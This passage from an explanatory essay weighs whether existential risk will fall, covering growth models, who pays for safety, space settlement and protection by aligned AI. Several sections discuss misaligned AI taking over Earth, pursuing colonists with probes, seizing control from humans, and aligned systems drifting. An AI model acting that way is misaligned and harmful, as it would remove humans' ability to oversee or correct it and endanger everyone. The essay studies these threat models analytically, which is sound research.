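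This is a good answer to Thorstad's objection about the cause of risk, because it allows people to become safer even if every new technology makes the world more dangerous by itself. But it works only if β is larger than α. Otherwise, people can't contain the risk without giving up nearly all consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger without showing it. Whether β is larger depends largely on whether protection against new weapons stays affordable, and the same uncertainty weakens the case for a lasting danger.

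Even when risk falls in the model, it may fall slowly. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which starts in 1949, the risk peaks around 2049 at a little under 0.2 percent per year, or about 16 percent per century if it stayed at that level. From 2024 onwards, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe of its own making. After the peak, the risk eventually halves only about every 170 years. It stays above 1 percent per century for more than six centuries, longer than Ord expects the dangerous period to last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so none of these dates is a forecast.

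Faster growth would make the risk decline sooner. In the same simulation, jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping growth for good makes catastrophe certain eventually, because existing technology always carries some risk. A reader of the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected to this feature of the original model, arguing that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the risk should fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous.

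The objection holds for transition risks but not for state risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if the danger comes from introducing new technologies, a complete halt is safest, and faster growth could raise or lower the total risk. A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), nevertheless concludes that if any dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

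#### Who would pay

The new model still assumes that society chooses the best balance between consumption and safety. Thorstad doubts this, because safety benefits everyone and each country would prefer others to pay for it. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, adds two more reasons for doubt. People not yet born have the most to lose from extinction, but can't vote or pay for protection. Companies also profit from making technology more powerful, while much of the benefit of making it safer goes to their rivals and to later generations.

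Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who calculated how much it would be worth spending to reduce existential risk from AI. In some of Jones's calculations, 1 percent of national income a year is justified even if people place no value on future generations, and in his main calculation the figure is above 8 percent. In 2020, 1 percent of world output was about 850 billion dollars. Ord estimated that the world then spent about 100 million dollars a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is probably far too low, because it leaves out the cost of safety regulations and efforts that also prevent smaller disasters. But actual spending would have to be thousands of times Ord's estimate to reach 1 percent of world output.

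Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusion that faster growth makes humanity safer. Growth may make people want more safety, but people still need a way to make countries and companies share the cost. Reducing risk through growth therefore depends on some of the unity Ord hopes for.

### Settling other planets

If humanity lived on several planets, a disaster on one wouldn't necessarily wipe us out. Sagan thought every civilisation that survives must eventually settle space for this reason, and Elon Musk has given it as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars.

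Settling other planets can greatly reduce the risk of extinction if disasters on different planets are independent. Suppose there are ten settlements, each able to survive alone, and each has a 1 in 6 chance of being destroyed in a given century. The chance of losing all ten in that century is about 1 in 60 million. But if there is also a 1 in 10 chance per century of a disaster that destroys every settlement, the total risk can't fall below 1 in 10, however many planets people settle.

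Ord doesn't think space settlement would be enough to end the danger, because he sees the risks to different planets as linked. He puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and thinks misaligned AI would probably affect every planet if it affected one. He considers the risks from disease, war and tyranny less closely linked, but still thinks each is more likely to strike one planet if it strikes another.

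Thorstad agrees. Settlements would protect people very well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risk makes up less than a thousandth of Ord's total. He doubts that an AI system able to take over the Earth would fail against a few colonists on Mars, or that people able to design a pathogen that kills everyone on Earth couldn't get it to nearby planets. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but he expects it to be many millennia before any exist.

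*Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024) replies that not every settlement would stay in contact. Some groups would leave Earth to get away from it, for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity. They might refuse all communication for fear of dangerous AI or ideas. A computer virus or misaligned AI sent as a signal couldn't reach a settlement that wasn't listening. Long distances would also make war difficult and give settlements less to fight about. If there were enough settlements, only a few would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

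This is a good objection to the claim that AI would almost certainly reach every planet. But silence protects a settlement only against threats that arrive as information. One reader replied that an AI system intent on killing everyone could send a probe, and that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answered that an attacker would need a strange motive to hunt down distant hermits, and that they might see the probe coming. His point about motive is more convincing, but it also applies to remote communities on Earth, so it is partly a reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction at all.

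Isolation is also much harder in space. Rendall suggests that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology, but nobody could live on Mars without it. Another reader pointed out that early settlements might depend on manufactured goods from Earth. A settlement that needed regular deliveries couldn't cut itself off, although it might outlast a temporary disaster and later help repopulate Earth.

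Timing is the greatest difficulty. If people need five centuries to build settlements that can survive alone, and the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century until then, humanity has only a 40 percent chance of getting that far. Settlements might help keep the risk down later, but humanity would probably need something else to survive the next few centuries. Rendall doesn't claim that settling space would be good overall, and accepts that it might create dangers worse than the present ones.

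### Protection by advanced AI

Advanced AI could lower the risk much sooner. It might help people detect new pathogens, develop vaccines, prevent wars and stop anyone from building dangerous weapons. Bostrom has suggested that it could put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. The omission is important because many people who expect the danger to end think AI will end it.

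*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. It finds 20 optimistic chains and 16 pessimistic ones on whether advanced AI would protect humanity or replace it. In six of the optimistic chains, superintelligent AI deals with threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. These counts show that speakers disagree but don't establish which side is right. Also, an AI system able to solve these problems might not be allowed to, or might not use its abilities that way.

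David Bernard, who wrote the Rethink Priorities report, makes such missing steps explicit. His 18 premises fall into four groups. Six concern the danger before AI makes people safe, including whether misaligned AI is a serious threat and whether humanity will survive other risks long enough to build aligned AI. Five concern whether aligned AI would then keep the risk low. Another five concern whether the future would be good, and the last two concern how to value it. Someone who predicts only that the risk will fall can ignore most of the premises about value, but not the five about keeping the risk low:

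| What would have to be true | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Aligned AI can deal with the other existential risks | Wars between great powers may be even harder to prevent than natural disasters |
| It also stops misaligned AI | People might have to give up freedoms they want to keep |
| It stays aligned indefinitely | Its goals could drift from one version to the next |
| Bad actors never control it | A system that obeys its developers will also obey them if they have bad aims |
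| No unknown danger defeats it | Later technologies may create threats that nobody has imagined |

Bernard shows how quickly uncertainty about each premise adds up. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56 percent. Under the same assumptions, the chance for the five premises in the table alone would be about 24 percent, or 59 percent if each had a 90 percent chance of being true.

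These calculations are probably too pessimistic. Bernard warns that some of his premises may be unnecessary and that many are likely to be true or false together. For example, an AI system powerful enough to prevent engineered pandemics would also be more likely to stop a misaligned rival. He offers the list as a starting point for research and doesn't give a probability for each premise. He also requires alignment to last indefinitely, which is stricter than necessary, because a long future is possible even with a very small risk of failure each century.

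Protecting humanity may be harder than destroying it, because protection has to succeed every time. An AI system powerful enough to destroy humanity might therefore not be powerful enough to protect it, even if the system were aligned. Rethink Priorities also notes that AI could speed up arms races and the development of dangerous biotechnology, and that making a system safer might make it less capable of dealing with other threats.

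Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe the upside-down U as a result for an economy in which humans are still in charge. If AI systems took control, people might want more safety as they grew richer but have no power to get it. So growth can't be relied on to deal with AI, and AI has to be aligned before growth can provide any protection.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), a second reply to Thorstad, Rendall argues that humanity may face the risk of creating superintelligent AI only once, and that a benign system might then remove the other risks for good. Even if this is unlikely, he thinks people could reasonably see a 5 or 10 percent chance that AI, space settlement or some unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why he hadn't said 0.5 or 50 percent, he replied that the estimate was his subjective judgement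 and might be too low. A chance of that size matters a great deal, but it is far too small to support a prediction that humanity will become safe.

The prediction becomes more reasonable the more someone trusts aligned AI. Suppose creating advanced AI carries a 20 percent risk and, if humanity survives, there is a 50 percent chance that AI keeps all later risk at 1 in 10,000 per century. Otherwise, the remaining risk stays at about 1 in 11 per century. Humanity then has about a 40 percent chance of lasting another 100 centuries, nearly all of it from the case in which AI makes people safe. If AI has only a 10 percent chance of doing so, humanity's chance falls to 8 percent.

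AI is the most important of the four routes because it is the only one that might reduce most of the risks in Ord's table within a century or so. It is also the least tested route, and AI is the largest danger in that table.

### What people have achieved so far

Astronomers have already lowered one existential risk, in a way that should last, by tracking the largest asteroids near the Earth. This cut the estimated risk of an impact at least a hundredfold. The asteroids they found were never going to hit the Earth in the next hundred years, so the work removed uncertainty rather than a physical threat. It still lowered the risk, because probability here depends on the available evidence.

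The asteroid case shows that a single risk can be reduced by as much as the prediction requires, but it is a poor guide to the human-made risks. Asteroids follow predictable paths and don't respond to what astronomers do, while a government or terrorist group can hide its work and look for gaps in the defences. Leaving an asteroid untracked also gives nobody an advantage over a rival. Even complete protection against asteroids would barely reduce a total risk of 1 in 6.

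Institutions that could keep human-made risks low are still at an early stage. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold, but the promise is voluntary and each company sets its own threshold. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks. The United States and China have no binding treaty on advanced AI. An institution that could keep AI risk low would need the power to inspect and the support of the countries that lead in AI. Even for nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia lost their last binding limits and inspections when New START expired in February 2026.
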